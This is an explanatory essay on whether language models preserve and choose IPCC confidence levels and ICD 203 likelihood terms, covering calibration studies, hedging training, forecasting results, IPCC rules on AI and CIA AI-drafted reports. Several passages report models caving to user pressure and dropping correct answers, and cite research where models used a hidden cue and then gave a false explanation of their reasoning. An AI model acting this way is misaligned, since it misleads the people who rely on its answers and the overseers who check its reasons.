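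The closest experiment from 2026 uses the US National Climate Assessment, which has confidence levels similar to the IPCC's. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 open models, none of them among the most capable, on 770 claims. The assessment assigns high confidence to 53.9% of the claims. Given only the claim, Mistral-7B chose the right level 52.9% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 31.8%. The smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, scored 54.2%, presumably by answering "high" almost every time.

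Adding evidence to the prompt usually improved the results. The fullest prompt included the IPCC's explanation of its confidence, often in the official terms, so it mainly tested whether a model could find the answer in the text it was given.

Users could also talk the models out of a correct answer. When a user cited researchers in favor of a level at the wrong end of the scale, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 52.9% to 4.3% if it saw only the claim. With the authors' explanation in the prompt, accuracy was still only 58.6%. A model asked to confirm that a finding has "very high confidence" may therefore agree even when that level is wrong.

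### Which way the errors go

Nobody has tested climate scientists on ClimateX, so it is unclear what a good score would be. The direction of a model's errors still matters, because a model that fills in a missing confidence label could make the finding look better supported than the IPCC judged it to be.

The shares and averages published for GPT-4 imply that about 95 of its 159 errors were overestimates of the IPCC's confidence. It overestimated 45 of the 50 low-confidence statements. It made 39 errors on medium-confidence statements, at least 38 of them overestimates. Its errors on high-confidence statements were more often underestimates.

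In the 2025 results, nearly all the models guessed too high on average. Llama 3 70B overestimated by 0.444 of a level and GPT-4o by 0.283, but Gemini 2.5 Pro without search by only 0.066. This bias is not very stable. GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed slightly too low on average in 2023 but 0.226 too high in the later results, perhaps because the prompt or the model version changed.

Low- and very-high-confidence statements must be rarer in the IPCC's reports than in the test set, because Lacombe and colleagues had to repeat them in RoBERTa's training data to match the test set. A model that labels every finding in a chapter would therefore probably make fewer large errors than the test suggests. But the IPCC's guidance limits low-confidence findings to areas of major concern, and GPT-4 almost always assigned low-confidence statements a higher level.

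In ClimateX, models also only have to give a confidence label. A model drafting a briefing might leave the label out, copy it from a nearby sentence or invent one, and none of these experiments measures how often each happens.

A model that can't find the IPCC's original confidence label should say so instead of guessing. Omitting the label obscures how confident the IPCC was, but a wrong label is worse because it looks official and gives the reader no reason to check it.

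## Whether a model's own "likely" matches how often it is right

A model that drafts an assessment without an analyst, as in the CIA's machine-written report, has to choose the likelihood terms itself. There is no source sentence to check them against, so the test is whether the statements it calls "likely" prove true as often as the scale requires. In 2026 some AI systems forecast about as well as the best human forecasters, but they gave their forecasts as numbers. The evidence on how models choose likelihood words is much less encouraging.

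### A hundred statements marked "likely"

Calibration is the match between stated probability and how often such statements prove true. Suppose a model marks 100 statements "likely" under ICD 203 (55 to 80%). If 68 prove true, its "likely" is well calibrated. If only 40 do, the model is overconfident, since a 40% chance is "unlikely" under ICD 203. If 90 do, it is underconfident and should have written "very likely". On the IPCC scale, 90 would still fit "likely", because that range extends to 100%.

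A small sample can't show whether a model's "likely" matches how often it is right. If its "likely" statements are true 68% of the time in the long run, a set of 100 will usually contain between 59 and 77 true ones. A set of 20 will usually contain between 10 and 17, or 50 to 85%, which extends past both ends of the ICD 203 range for "likely".

The total can also look right when "likely" is wrong for each subject. Suppose 50 of the 100 statements are about chemistry and 48 of those are true, while the other 50 are about foreign politics and only 20 are true. The total is still 68, which fits "likely", but the model should have called the chemistry statements "almost certain" and the political ones "unlikely".

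Chatbots have often done badly even by looser standards. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) found calibration errors of up to 44% in five commercial models. It also describes a test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but used a hedge such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its answers.

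### What GPT-4o's phrases were worth

The numbers from Petridis and colleagues measure what models take "likely" to mean, not how often models are right when they write it. Duan, Liu and colleagues studied the second question in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. They first built a table of what 115 expressions mean to people, using earlier studies with an average of 336 ratings per expression. The table puts "likely" at 0.655 and "very likely" at 0.853. The earlier studies are not fully consistent with each other, and "absolutely certain" (0.920) is below "certain" (0.962).

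They then asked models quiz and exam questions, told them to include such expressions in their answers, and used the values people had given those expressions to predict which answers were right. The predictions were better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where its wrong answers tended to express more confidence than its right ones.

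Their method VOCAL replaces the human values with values learned from the model's own record. Each expression gets a value between 0 and 1, and an answer with several expressions gets their average, c. With z = 1 for a right answer and z = 0 for a wrong one, VOCAL looks for the values that minimize the average of

−z log c − (1 − z) log(1 − c)

The penalty is larger when a wrong answer gets a high value or a right answer gets a low one. If "likely" is the only confidence expression in 40 answers and 28 of them are right, the penalty is smallest when the value of "likely" is 28/40 = 0.70. The learned value of an expression is therefore roughly how often the model is right when it uses that expression.

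Rare expressions would get unreliable values this way, so VOCAL adds a second penalty when similar expressions have different values. It measures similarity by the short sequences, presumably of three letters, that two expressions share. By that measure, "likely" is closer to "unlikely" (0.67) than to "very likely" (0.44), and it shares no sequences with "probable". The penalty is weak, but it may pull some values in the wrong direction.

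The table shows some of the values for GPT-4o on science exam questions.

| Expression | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Confident | 0.900 | 0.839 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| Almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Think | 0.490 | 0.645 |
| Very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| Likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |

The table's values for GPT-4o seem to have been rescaled. Taken literally, they would mean that GPT-4o was wrong every time it wrote "likely" and about two times in three when it wrote "very likely", which is hard to believe. They are also all multiples of 1/31, as they would be if the original values, rounded to two decimals, had spanned 0.31 and been stretched to run from 0 to 1. Duan and colleagues rescaled scores in a similar way for another test. If they did so here, the table still gives the order of the expressions, but the real gap in accuracy between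 "absolutely certain" and "likely" was only about 31 percentage points.

GPT-4o was right more often when it wrote "I think" than when it wrote "very likely" or "almost certain", although people read "I think" as the weakest of the three. An analyst who applied the ICD 203 table to these answers would put more trust in the less accurate ones.

The learned values predicted which answers were right better than the human values did. For GPT-4o on school mathematics, the chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one rose from 0.41 to about 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5. Values learned from one model also worked fairly well on other models, at 0.60 to 0.72.

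VOCAL's scores needed further correction before they could serve as probabilities. On three sets of mathematics and medical questions, they differed from GPT-4o's actual success rate by an average of 13 percentage points, which a standard statistical adjustment reduced to 3. An agency could measure how often a model is right when it uses "almost certain" and substitute the official term for that rate, provided that the rate stays the same on new subjects.

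### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning across subjects

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions to see whether each model uses a given hedge at a consistent level of confidence, even if people use the hedge differently. A model that always writes "perhaps" when it is 90% sure would confuse people, but a table converting its hedges to probabilities could fix that.

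The study estimated how sure a model was by asking it the same question 20 more times and having a second model compare the new answers with the original. Confidence is 1 minus the share of new answers that contradict the original, and an answer that neither supports nor contradicts it counts as half a contradiction. If 15 answers agree, 3 contradict and 2 do neither, confidence is 1 − (3 + 1)/20 = 0.80. The model's value for "likely" on a set of questions is its average confidence over every sentence with "likely".

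The first two columns of the table show the average distance, in percentage points, between these values and the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. The last column shows how much the values of different hedges varied within a question set, as a percentage of their mean.

| Model | Same question set | Different question set | Spread of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 12 | 8% |
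| GPT-5 | 11 | 26 | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11 | 13 | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 21 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 29 | 29% |

GPT-5's hedges were fairly stable within one set of questions, but on a different set the average error was 26 points, slightly more than the full width of ICD 203's range for "likely" (25 points). Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, but partly because its hedges had such similar values that any of them would have predicted its confidence about equally well. This kind of stability is of little use to an institution that needs "likely" and "very likely" to mean different things.

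Liu and Cohan measured how consistently 13 models ordered their hedges from one subject to another. When they counted the absence of a hedge as one of the expressions, the correlation was at least 0.68 for 11 of the models. When they left it out, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These two models could distinguish a hedged answer from an unhedged one, but they ordered the hedges themselves much less reliably.

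The same hedge also tended to go with higher confidence on easier sets of questions. Telling the models that they had excellent self-awareness made their hedges even less distinct. Liu and Cohan conclude that larger models use hedges more stably, but GPT-5 had the same error across question sets as the much smaller GPT-5 Nano.

The models gave short answers with minimal reasoning and chose their own hedges. A model with the ICD 203 table in its instructions might do better. Under this measure of confidence, a model that repeats the same mistake 20 times also counts as fully confident. Researchers call a match between wording and this kind of confidence "faithful" calibration, to distinguish it from a match between wording and the facts.

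### Training models to hedge faithfully

Training can teach models to hedge more faithfully. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (October 2025), Eikema, Ilia and colleagues had three small open models answer each training question ten times. They measured how well the answers agreed, added a hedge to match, and trained the models on the result. They used "likely" for 55 to 70% agreement, "quite likely" up to 80% and "very likely" up to 90%. Together, the first two ranges match ICD 203's range for "likely".

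The faithfulness score is 1 minus the average gap between how sure the wording sounds and how well the sampled answers agree. If an answer sounds 95% sure and the agreement is 40%, it scores 0.45. A model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence gets about 0.5 overall.

The untrained models scored 0.52 or 0.53, and asking them to hedge raised their scores only to between 0.55 and 0.59. Training raised the scores to between 0.71 and 0.79 when the hedge was part of the sentence. After training, the largest model's accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points on three sets of questions. A different set of hedges worked just as well, so an institution's own terms probably would too.

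On questions about little-known people and works, the largest model labeled more than half of its own answers "impossible" or "almost impossible". In one case, it named a film's director but called it "unlikely" that this person had directed it. Such labels accurately reflect the model's uncertainty, but they would look strange in a briefing, where "I don't know" would be more useful.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, separated the number from the word. Their June 2026 method trains a model to attach a numerical confidence to every sentence, and rewards it when the number is close to the agreement among its sampled answers. The model also has to predict what share of its numbers will be close enough. A second score measures how good this prediction was:

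Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

A model that predicts 90% and achieves 40% gets Z = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If an answer's faithfulness reward is above its group's average, training multiplies that advantage by 1 + Z, so the model learns most from answers that were both faithful and well judged. Another language model then rewrites the text, replacing each number with a suitable hedge.

The table gives average results on ten tasks. The faithfulness score is a revised version of the 2025 one, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

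| Model | Faithfulness | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 0.60 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2025 method | 0.66 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2026 method | 0.82 | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3 8B, 2025 method | 0.67 | 38% |
| Qwen3 8B, 2026 method | 0.83 | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 78% |

Models trained with the new method on only one task scored at least 0.80 on every task. GPT-5 and Gemini scored lower, even with a prompt designed to improve their hedging, but they gave far more correct answers. A reader might therefore still prefer them to a small model that hedges better.

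Both methods teach a model to report its own uncertainty, so a model that is confident in a mistaken belief will still state it confidently. Liu and colleagues note that matching a model's confidence can conflict with matching the facts, and that the right priority depends on the use. An intelligence agency has to prioritize the facts, because ICD 203 defines "likely" as the probability of an event.

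### Why quiz answers differ from forecasts

A model's uncertainty about a quiz question, which has a known answer, comes from missing information. In forecasting, though, even a perfectly informed forecaster may have to give an event a 70% chance, because the outcome is not yet settled.

Agreement between repeated answers is therefore a poor guide to the probability of an event. Suppose the evidence gives a governing coalition a 70% chance of collapsing before June. A model that has to answer yes or no might answer yes all 20 times, since a collapse is more likely than not. Its answers would then agree 100% of the time, and either training method would teach it to sound certain when the correct term is "likely". The model would have to estimate the probability directly, and repeating the estimate would show only how stable it is.

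Success rates from quizzes don't carry over well to other questions either, because they depend on how hard the questions are. If an agency found that a model's "very likely" was right 85% of the time on science questions, it would still know little about how often the model's "very likely" is right on troop movements.

### Forecasting results in 2026

Forecasting tournaments are a better test, because the models have to give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet. Most tournaments use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

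By such measures, AI systems have caught up with very good human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In summer 2026, a team of professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus beat the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). That gap was not significant, and it was down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

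The comparison on ForecastBench is less reliable. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute is comparing AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts that are two years old. Some of the questions also come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market's current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the site did worse than they would have by copying that price, and that none reliably beat it. Intelligence analysts seldom have such a price to start from.

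A good Brier score also doesn't prove good calibration. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests models on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket, points out that the score can change even when calibration doesn't. If home teams win 45% of football matches, someone who gives every home team a 45% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a strong team from a weak one.

Studies that measured calibration directly have mixed results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models with the Metaculus community on 568 questions. The models' Brier scores were between 0.16 and 0.18, against 0.084 for the community. The models also overestimated how often events would happen, especially at probabilities between 30 and 70%. Events they put at about 50% usually happened less often than that, so some events that such a model calls a "roughly even chance" may belong under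 "unlikely".

In football, *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias. The probabilities for home wins, draws and away wins broadly matched the results, though not in every range. The models also rated their overall confidence separately, which was useful for ranking forecasts. The outcome the model considered most likely occurred in 49.8% of matches in the lowest confidence group and 73.1% in the highest. But the rating was not a probability of being right, so translating a rating of 80 into "very likely" in a briefing would be a mistake.

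Some of the good calibration may come from software around the model. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. It adds a statistical correction to counter biases in the model's forecasts. A chatbot has no such correction unless someone adds it. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialized forecasting systems.

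Since models are better at forecasting than at choosing hedging terms, it would make sense to ask the model for a probability, correct it using the model's past record, and use a simple program to look up the official term. The program would never label 70% "very likely" under ICD 203. Nobody appears to have tested this whole procedure on intelligence questions.

### Judgements that nobody can score

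Many intelligence judgements never get a clear outcome. An agency may never learn why a foreign leader moved troops, or whether a secret program existed. A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. Nobody can score a judgement that depends on a condition, such as the end of sanctions, if that condition isn't met. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the open problems for AI, even though AI now does well on ordinary forecasting questions.

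A single outcome proves little, even when it is clear. In 1951 Kent put the odds of an attack on Yugoslavia at 65 to 35 in favour. The attack never came, but this doesn't show that he was wrong, because about one in three such forecasts should fail. Checking whether a model's "likely" is right often enough takes many comparable judgements, and an agency may not have that many on one subject.

An agency can test the model on related questions whose answers do become known, such as whether a government will fall or a treaty will pass by a certain date. This would reveal a general tendency to overestimate. But the model could still be well calibrated on elections and badly calibrated on secret weapons programs. Liu and Cohan found this kind of shift between subjects.

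Confidence levels are even harder to check because they rate the evidence. A model's success rate can't show whether it chose the right level, so someone has to examine the evidence it used.

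## IPCC reports: limits on AI drafting and readers who use chatbots

IPCC authors choose the confidence and likelihood ratings, and the rules for the next report forbid them from using AI to write the text. These rules bind only the people who produce the report, so readers who ask a chatbot about it may still get wording that no author chose.

IPCC authors have good reason to want AI's help. The climate literature doubles about every five to six years. Al Khourdajie (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, notes that the studies cited by the IPCC amounted to 60% of those in a large database at its first assessment, but only about 15% by its sixth. Reviewers also send more comments, and authors must answer every one. According to IPCC (2026) slides, the first draft of the Special Report on Climate Change and Cities received 30,000 comments,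 compared with 13,000 at the same stage for the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming.

### Rules for the report on cities

The cities report is the first product of the IPCC's seventh assessment cycle. The scientists who lead the IPCC's working groups and their support staff issued a guidance note on AI, and the IPCC's *Background material* summarizes the October 2025 version. Under the note, authors are fully responsible for the text they deliver. They should not use AI to write assessment text, draw scientific conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. They may use it for tasks such as translation, searching the literature and organizing datasets if they document the use and verify the results.

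A seven-page table lists common uses of AI by task, each color-coded as permitted, allowed with caution or prohibited. Each chapter team must declare its use of AI on a form. Support staff check all submitted material for AI use and plagiarism.

Even a permitted use of AI can affect a confidence rating before drafting begins. Suppose 20 studies look for a trend and 15 find it, so a simple count gives 75% agreement. If an AI search tool misses four of the five dissenting studies because they aren't in English, the authors will see 94% agreement (15 of 16) and may choose "high confidence" instead of "medium". Al Khourdajie raises the general question of how authors should allow for a tool's biases when judging the amount and consistency of the evidence.

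Translation can also change a scale term. The IPCC's Spanish summaries use "probable" for "likely". If an author drafts a sentence in Spanish and a model translates the word as the English "probable", the draft loses the IPCC's defined term.

Software that looks for AI-written text or plagiarism would miss both the translation error and the missing studies. Comparing the scale terms before and after each use of AI would catch the error, but finding the studies would require a better search.

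### The UN Environment Programme's rules

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), one of the IPCC's two parent organizations, set stricter conditions for its seventh Global Environment Outlook. Experts had to draft all text, research and graphics themselves, and could not put AI-generated text directly into manuscripts. They needed UNEP's prior approval to use generative AI for anything else, and each publication had to disclose such use.

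UNEP decided on each use in advance, whereas the IPCC sorts uses into categories and relies on declarations and later checks. The IPCC's approach is easier to manage with hundreds of authors, but it depends more on their honesty. According to the background paper's summary, neither organization has a special rule for scale terms. Either could easily add a rule that only human authors may insert, remove or change these terms.

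A complete ban on AI would also rule out translation tools, which would mainly disadvantage authors who are not native English speakers. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (2026), cite a survey in which such researchers needed 91% more time to read papers and 51% more to write them.

### Can AI assign a confidence level?

A steering committee prepared the background paper for two IPCC workshops at the University of Reading on 10–12 February 2026. One of its tables lists things that AI cannot do, including assigning confidence or likelihood ratings. According to the paper, this is because ratings require human judgement, an understanding of the physical mechanisms and expert knowledge that may not be published yet. The paper adds that general-purpose models tend to be overconfident.

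The committee's members write that the limits in this table "reflect the inherent architecture" of AI systems and that incremental improvements won't remove them. The IPCC has not reviewed or endorsed the paper, and each section gives only its own authors' views.

The evidence does not support a claim that strong. Models guess IPCC confidence levels poorly when they see only the statement, but they did better in Lu's experiment when they also saw the IPCC's discussion of the evidence, so part of the problem was missing information. Unpublished knowledge is also missing information, since an author could put it in the prompt.

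According to the same table, AI cannot reason about genuinely novel situations. This is hard to reconcile with how well AI systems now forecast events. The paper is also somewhat inconsistent, since another of its tables lists "confidence calibration" as a possible task for small, specialized language models.

Even with the evidence, the models in Lu's experiment often chose the wrong level, so none of this shows that a model can rate climate findings well.

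Al Khourdajie distinguishes "addressable" limitations, which better engineering can reduce, from "inherent" ones, which require rules and careful users. On this view, simple factual errors are addressable, but the loss of nuance and calibrated wording is inherent, because a language model produces probable text and may drop the qualifiers. That reasoning is incomplete, because when the model's input contains "likely (high confidence)", those same words may well be the most probable output.

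The experiments suggest that instructions can reduce the problem with rewording but not eliminate it. A developer can avoid rewording by having a program copy the original sentence, which Al Khourdajie recommends for key findings.

A better argument against AI ratings is that a model may misreport its reasons for them. The IPCC wants a traceable account of how its authors weighed the evidence for each key finding. Al Khourdajie cites research in which reasoning models used a hidden cue to reach an answer, then gave a different, plausible explanation. A model might choose "medium confidence", perhaps correctly, because a sentence contains the word "suggest", then write a convincing paragraph that falsely attributes the choice to the quality of the studies.

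People also invent reasons after the fact, but an IPCC rating comes from a team whose members can challenge one another, and reviewers can question the team in writing. This objection will be much weaker if researchers develop a reliable way to check why a model chose a rating.

These publications don't provide independent support for one another. Al Khourdajie and Oliver Geden both co-wrote the article by Buck and colleagues, and Geden also sat on the steering committee for the workshops. The background paper cites Al Khourdajie's essay and an earlier working paper by Buck and others.

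### What the Panel has decided

At its session in Hangzhou, China, in early 2025, the Panel (the 195 governments that run the IPCC) agreed to hold the workshops. Under the IPCC's 2025 proposal, authors were to receive the recommendations before the first Lead Author Meeting of the new cycle, but the recommendations came too late. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026), authors from the three main reports held their first joint meeting in December 2025, two months before the workshops. The leaders of the cities report, whose authors were already at work, planned to adopt the recommendations on AI as far as possible.

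It is not clear what those recommendations are. The University of Reading's *IPCC Workshops Impact Report* confirms that the workshops produced some but does not list them. According to the IPCC's web page on the workshops, the steering committee is responsible for preparing reports. The IPCC (2026) report on the workshop about Indigenous, local and other knowledge is dated June 2026 and carries a notice that the Panel has not endorsed it. It is uncertain whether the IPCC has released the corresponding report on Methods of Assessment, the workshop that dealt with AI.

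The Panel has had little time to discuss AI since then. In March 2026 it postponed the review of its Principles and Procedures, due every five years, to future sessions. That review would be a natural place to add a permanent rule on AI. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) lists the IPCC's possible use of AI among the topics of the October session in Addis Ababa, which the chair suspended after governments failed to agree on a publication schedule or a budget.

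Bomzan (2026) reported in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* that the Panel planned to discuss only those two items when it met again online. The Panel agreed on a 2027 budget but postponed the talks on the schedule, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

A comprehensive AI policy would need consensus among the same governments that had failed to agree on a schedule at six meetings in a row. For now, author teams and their support staff largely choose the methods, and the rules for the cities report don't automatically apply to the other reports in the cycle.

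### Why governments and authors have to agree on the words

An IPCC scale term goes through several rounds of review before it reaches a policymaker. The authors meet four times, for a week each time. Outside experts comment on one full draft, then experts and governments comment on the next draft and a first version of the Summary for Policymakers. Governments comment on the summary once more, then approve it line by line. If approval changes the summary, the authors may revise the underlying chapters to match, a step the IPCC calls "trickle-back".

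By the time an IPCC report is finished, many people have had a chance to object to a word such as "likely", and the authors have had to defend it, as they did with "virtually certain" in 2021. If a model had chosen the term, the authors would have had to work out a justification or trust the model's explanation.

Buck and colleagues argue that the IPCC exists to provide a scientific consensus that governments accept as legitimate, and that AI could help with the science but undermine this acceptance. Once countries have approved a finding, they usually don't reopen it at UN climate negotiations. Even if a model picks the same term as the authors, it can't approve that term on a government's behalf.

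Under this argument, the choice of label stays with the authors, but AI can still check their work. Author teams don't always apply the uncertainty guidance consistently. A model could flag a finding labeled "high confidence" where the chapter describes the evidence as limited, and the team would then decide whether to change the label.

Tired authors might simply accept the model's suggestions. One question in the background paper is how the IPCC can prevent this when volume or time pressure is high, and 30,000 comments create both. It would be safer for the team to agree on a rating before consulting the model, so that the model's suggestion can't influence the discussion from the start.

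### What happens when readers ask a chatbot

The sixth assessment runs to about 8,000 pages, so it makes sense for readers to ask a chatbot where to look or what the report found. Buck and colleagues warn that such tools "risk diluting the IPCC's carefully chosen language around uncertainty and confidence". They give this warning in one of four scenarios for the period up to 2030, a scenario where people rely on AI agents for much of their professional work. The scenarios are thought experiments, and the article doesn't measure how often dilution occurs. Measurements by Belem and colleagues and by Du and colleagues make the concern realistic, although neither team used IPCC text.

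A chatbot built on IPCC reports typically uses retrieval-augmented generation. Software divides the reports into passages, finds those that seem closest in meaning to the question and adds them to the prompt, and a model writes an answer from them. A scale term can lose its meaning at several points:

- The software may cut a passage just before the confidence level in brackets.
- The table that defines "likely" is usually in another part of the report, so the search may not return it with the finding.
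- The search may confuse related concepts and return a finding about a different region or emissions scenario, with a label that doesn't fit the question.
- The model may drop the label while rewording the sentence, or apply one label to several findings.

In the ClimateX statement that sea level "will rise", for example, only the label shows that the IPCC had low confidence. If the software cuts off the label, a chatbot that copies the remaining words exactly will still make the finding sound certain.

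Chatbots can also misstate how far scientists agree. For example, Al Khourdajie says a model might present a debate with a majority and a minority view as unanimous. Since IPCC confidence levels depend partly on agreement, this error hides part of the reason for a cautious label.

### Early chatbots built on IPCC reports

ChatClimate, a chatbot from 2023, is an early example of this approach. Al Khourdajie says it draws mainly on the sixth assessment and is designed to preserve references and confidence levels, but that description doesn't show how often the confidence levels survived. Al Khourdajie also mentions experiments in which specialized chatbots had trouble interpreting "acceleration" in IPCC texts. These early systems are weak evidence of how well a chatbot from late 2026 would do.

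To test a current chatbot, researchers could ask it about several hundred IPCC findings in ordinary language, without mentioning uncertainty. They would count an answer as faithful only if it kept the likelihood term and confidence level and applied them to the same claim as the IPCC did. They should also record whether the chatbot found the right passage, because a failed search and an inaccurate paraphrase need different fixes.

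Suppose a chatbot finds the right passage for 90% of questions and, when it does, keeps the finding's stated certainty 60% of the time. It would then report 54% of findings faithfully (0.9 × 0.6). Perfect search would raise this only to 60%, while perfect wording would raise it to 90%. These rates are roughly in line with Gemini's ClimateX results with web search and with the medical summaries that Du and colleagues tested, although those were different tasks. If IPCC chatbots behave similarly, their developers should improve the wording before the search.

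Al Khourdajie advises users to check answers against the original reports and to distrust answers that lack precise citations or uncertainty terms. This is good advice for people who already know the IPCC's system. Someone who has never seen a confidence level won't notice that one is missing, so the developer has to make sure it appears.

### Should the IPCC run its own chatbot?

The International Energy Agency has launched a chatbot for its *World Energy Outlook 2024*, and Buck and colleagues discuss whether the IPCC should offer one too. An official chatbot might lead to fewer conflicting interpretations. But two policymakers who asked it about melting permafrost could still get slightly different summaries, because models generate text partly at random.

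Developers can remove most of this variation by setting the temperature to zero. Buck and colleagues point out that this makes a chatbot consistent without making it accurate, and a chatbot that turned "likely" into "will" would then make the same mistake for everyone. Readers would also have more reason to believe the mistake if the chatbot were on an official site.

The safest official tool would work more like a search engine, showing the approved sentence word for word with its confidence level, the range for any likelihood term and a link to the chapter. Printing the range next to each term worked well for readers in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues. If the tool also explained the sentence in simpler language, it could keep the original visible beside the explanation.

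An official tool wouldn't stop people from using other chatbots. For those chatbots, Buck and colleagues suggest that the IPCC could prepare datasets of its key statements, figures and confidence language, make agreements with large AI companies, or license tools that use its findings. A useful dataset would label each statement with its region, period and scenario, as well as its likelihood and confidence terms. The IPCC could also require a tool to pass a test of how often it preserves those terms before licensing it.

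Buck and colleagues expect that, in a world of AI agents, the IPCC would have to write for software as well as people. Writing "likely (high confidence)" every time would help both, because a retrieved passage won't include the convention that a likelihood given alone implies at least high confidence. This would add only two words each time.

### Rival assessments made with AI

In another scenario, people come to trust AI answers more than human experts. Political or scientific groups then use AI to produce "shadow versions" of IPCC reports from the same literature. They might publish one during the review and accuse the IPCC of ignoring better input. Readers could choose whichever version suited them, and government delegations could bring their own AI analyses to the approval session.

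The IPCC's vocabulary would make a report written by a language model look more authoritative than it is. Anyone can tell a model to write "likely" and "high confidence" in the IPCC's style, but nobody would have reviewed the ratings or had to defend them before governments.

A rival report could still be right about a particular finding. If it assigned "medium confidence" where the IPCC had chosen "high", the difference might reveal a real weakness, or it might be the kind that also occurs between competent teams of experts. Critics could present either as proof of an error. Running the model several times would help to tell them apart, because a model that switches between "medium" and "high" on the same evidence gives little reason to doubt the IPCC's choice. A consistent answer could still be wrong, so someone would have to examine the studies.

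Buck and colleagues consider whether each chapter team should create an AI version of its chapter and explain where its own judgement differs. This could make the value of the authors' expertise clearer, but would add to their workload and might demoralize them. An AI version of only the main findings in the Summary for Policymakers would be more manageable and would prepare the authors for the objections governments are most likely to raise.

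## AI drafting in intelligence analysis

The IPCC keeps AI out of its assessment text, but the CIA has used AI to write an intelligence report and plans to give analysts AI assistants that draft judgements. American analytic products must follow ICD 203, which requires them to give a likelihood term, state how confident the analyst is, explain why the judgement is uncertain and, where appropriate, say what would change it. Software can check whether a draft contains these elements, but usually can't tell from the draft alone whether they are right.

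### The CIA's machine-written report

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said on April 9, 2026, that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Speaking at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, he also said that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no human took part in the writing. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relies on Politico's account, calls the report "fully autonomous".

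People must still have been involved in the report, presumably by choosing the subject, giving the system access to sources and deciding what to do with the result. Ellis does not seem to have disclosed the topic, the model, the intended readers or whether an analyst checked the text. It is also unknown whether or how the report expressed likelihood. If it only summarized collected information, it may have contained no judgement that needed a likelihood term.

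The planned assistants could affect far more reports. Ellis said that these "coworkers" would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, the rules for sound analysis. Semafor reports that the CIA wants the assistants in all its analytic platforms within two years. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

Drafting a key judgement is hard to separate from thinking, although Ellis also said that the assistant "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Suppose an analyst's notes describe four sources, three of whom expect a governing coalition to collapse. If the assistant writes "The coalition will likely collapse before June", the draft assigns the collapse a probability of 55 to 80%. The analyst can change the word, but first has to notice that the assistant introduced that probability. Editing carries a similar risk,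 since Claude Haiku removed a student's "perhaps" when asked to fix grammar.

### Later news and other countries

The CIA has remained willing to take risks in adopting AI since April. Its director, John Ratcliffe, said, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). In September, the National Security Agency's cybersecurity chief said that AI tools could speed up work that takes days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves*).

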